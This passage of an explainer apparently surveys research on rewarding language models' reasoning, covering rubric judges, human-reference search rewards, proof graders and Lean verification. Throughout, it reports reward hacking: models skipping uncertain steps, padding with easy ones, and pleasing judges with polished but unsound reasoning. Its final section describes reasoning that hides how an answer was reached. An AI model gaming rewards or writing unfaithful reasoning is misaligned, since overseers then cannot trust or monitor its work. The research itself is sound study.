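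Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct answers from the PROF-trained model and 8% of those from the GRPO-trained model, compared with 26% in the sample from the untrained model. GRPO used only outcome rewards, so these alone seem to have removed most of the flaws. Yet when Ding and colleagues trained the same base model with outcome rewards, the flawed share stayed near 30% throughout training. The two groups used different problems and different judges, and the reported rate of flawed reasoning depends heavily on both.

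### Giving the judge a reference

Reasoning is easier to judge with a description of what good reasoning about the particular problem should contain. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides such a description as a rubric for each problem. A *Miracle Step* is a jump to a correct result without a derivation. In one response, a model asked to find a pair of functions tries two pairs that fail, then writes down the right pair without explanation and tests it for a single number.

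To find the source of these jumps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer immediately and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other kinds of flawed positive. The model may therefore have memorized some answers during earlier training and attached them to failed derivations. They acknowledge that the evidence for memorization is only correlational.

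Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, which have to accept any valid method. They ask, for instance, whether the solution proves a pattern or only tests a few cases. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to score responses from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and that score replaced the checker's reward. On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the results were:

| Reward | Problems with a correct answer | Problems with a correct answer and sound reasoning |
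|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 across the evaluation. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the model writing out more of its reasoning.

Gemini also supplied the training scores for the rubric model and judged whether the final solutions were sound, so a shared bias could favour the rubric-trained model. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90) and no preference for either model. Even so, a judge has many chances to accept a flawed solution across 1,024 attempts.

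Rubrics did help detect flawed positives. The rubric model had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a model that had only a general list of flaws and 0.38 for a PRM. But 17.6% of the correct responses that earned a perfect 10 were still flawed. The experiment also cannot separate the value of rubrics from the skill of the model that wrote them.

A more direct test of what a reference adds comes from Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaPRL*. They trained agents that search large images by zooming in on one region after another. The researchers recorded how a person searched the image for each of 1,104 questions, which took about 28 hours of work. A judge then compared the agent's search with the person's and gave it a score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as whether the agent had seen enough evidence for its answer. The reward is:

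reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × search score

A wrong answer earns nothing, however careful the search. Holding the rest of the training fixed, Chen, Niu and colleagues changed what the judge had to compare the search with:

| Reference for the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No judge, answers only | 34.0% |
| None | 36.4% |
| Search path written by a model that knew the answer | 39.9% |
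| Human search of the same image | 44.3% |
| Human search for a different question | 28.6% |

The judge alone added 2.4 points, and the human record added another 7.9. With mismatched records, the agent did worse than with no judge, so the gain came mostly from information about the particular image and question. Part of the gain also reflects a weak start, because teaching the agent to zoom had lowered its accuracy from 40.1% to 31.4%. With a stronger starting version, the advantage over outcome-only training shrank from 10.3 points to 5.9.

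Chen, Niu and colleagues also report that outcome-only training made searches worse on the hardest questions. Accuracy there rose from 6.6% to 8.5%, while the average search score of correct answers fell from 71.5 to 65.6. This is weak evidence, because those percentages are only about 7 and 9 correct answers out of 106 questions.

Judging the reasoning early helped in their experiments. After 400 prompts with the search reward, training on 600 more with outcome rewards raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points over three runs. When the first 400 prompts also used outcome rewards, the second stage added only 0.9 points. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found that penalizing flawed positives from the outset slowed learning. The search agents had already trained on examples of good searches, which may have made them less dependent on lucky answers.

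### Judges that reward what reads well

The main objection to all these methods is that a judge may reward reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that is good. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Thyme*, tested several extra rewards for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or rotate them. Each extra reward counted only if the answer was right:

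reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × extra reward) + 0.5 × format reward

| Extra reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.59 |
| Quality of the reasoning | 62.91 |
| Share of the code that runs | 64.54 |
| Consistency between reasoning and answer | 65.68 |

The same large model judged quality and consistency. For quality, it read the whole response and rated the writing and logic. For consistency, it read only the last 500 characters of the reasoning and decided whether they matched the answer. The narrower consistency check helped, but the quality score did not. Zhang, Lu and colleagues call the quality score highly subjective and "easy to 'hack'". The drop of 0.68 points is small, so it is better evidence that the quality score was useless than that it did serious harm.

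Other attempts show more clearly how a model can satisfy a judge. Ding and colleagues tried rewarding the proportion of correct steps before the first error, and the model learned to leave out any step it was unsure of, so its reasoning had fewer visible mistakes but larger gaps. When Xie and colleagues made CAPO's penalty for wrong steps too strong, the model wrote long series of easy, correct steps, and its accuracy fell.

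Counting the judge's score only for correct answers stops a model from earning reward for a wrong answer with convincing reasoning. Among correct answers, polished but unsound reasoning can still raise the score.

A judge's flags can also become less reliable as training succeeds. Suppose a judge catches 90% of correct responses with flawed reasoning and wrongly flags 5% of those with sound reasoning. If 30% of correct responses have flawed reasoning, about one flag in nine is wrong. If training reduces that share to 5%, about half of the flags are wrong, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. A fixed penalty per flag then falls on sound reasoning about as often as on flawed reasoning.

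The better results above suggest that a judge does better with a narrow question, with a rubric or human record for the specific problem, or with training that makes it locate the error. Its judgments still need to be checked against people's, and most of the human checks so far cover small samples.

### Grading proofs and checking the grader

For a mathematical proof, the reasoning is the product. The problem usually states the conclusion, so there is no final answer for a program to check. DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) therefore relies on a trained grader. The grader lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound reasoning with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. DeepSeek trained it on proofs that experts had scored, with a reward of:

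1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

This reward has a loophole much like the one in outcome rewards. The grader can correctly give a bad proof 0 but justify the score with invented errors. DeepSeek closed the loophole with a second model that checks whether the reported errors exist and support the score. It multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's rating, so a correct score with an invented error earns little. The average quality of the grader's reports, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

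The grader then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. The model also assesses its own proof, and the accuracy of that assessment determines 24% of its reward. If a proof deserves 0, rating it perfect earns nothing, but identifying the flaw can earn 0.24. This encourages the model to find and fix mistakes before it submits. With a large amount of computation per problem, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

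The second model is also a learned judge, so it can make the same mistakes as the grader. But its task is easier, because confirming that a reported error is real takes less skill than finding every error in a long proof.

### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof replaces the judge with a small, trusted program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof. The model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, where every statement has an exact meaning. The reward is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise. Google DeepMind used this kind of feedback to train AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated them into Lean.

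Two errors can't cancel in a Lean proof. Lean would reject B at its first line, because 25% of 40 is not 15. In the chess experiments, an engine could check particular claims about a position, but Lean checks everything the conclusion depends on.

Formal checking establishes that the theorem, as written, follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem expresses the original problem. If someone translates "25% off" as "$25 off", D's answer of $10 has a valid proof. A valid proof can also be a poor explanation. It may prove facts that it never uses, such as that 40 is even, or run to thousands of lines that no reader could follow.

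Accepted proofs are all valid but still get the same score, so favoring clear or relevant ones requires another reward. Much of what people want from reasoning, such as a fair weighing of evidence or a helpful explanation, has no formal version to check.

### When the visible reasoning earns the reward

People also read a model's reasoning to find out how it reached its answer. Rewarding that text can make it a less faithful record. If a judge penalizes signs of guessing, the model can avoid the penalty either by not guessing or by hiding that it guessed.

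A model that remembers the answer to a problem might jump straight to it when trained with outcome rewards, and a reader would notice the gap. If the model is rewarded for sound reasoning, it might instead learn to write a plausible derivation that ends at the remembered answer. Every line could be true, and the judge would be right to call the derivation sound, but a reader could no longer tell from the text where the answer came from. Detecting this requires a test of causal importance, which measures whether the answer changes when the reasoning does.

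One option is to separate the model's working notes from its submitted solution and grade only the solution. The model can then try ideas, make mistakes and admit doubts in its notes without penalty, but the derivation it submits must satisfy the judge. For the shirt problem, the notes could contain B's false discount as long as the submission calculated the discount correctly.

This removes the direct incentive to tidy up the notes but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. The same parameters produce the notes and the graded solutions, so habits learned from the solutions may spread to the notes, and outcome rewards can still make the notes shorter or harder to read. Leaving the notes ungraded also means giving up direct training on their steps. Developers who want both to reward each step of a model's thinking and to use that thinking to monitor the model have to decide which matters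 more.
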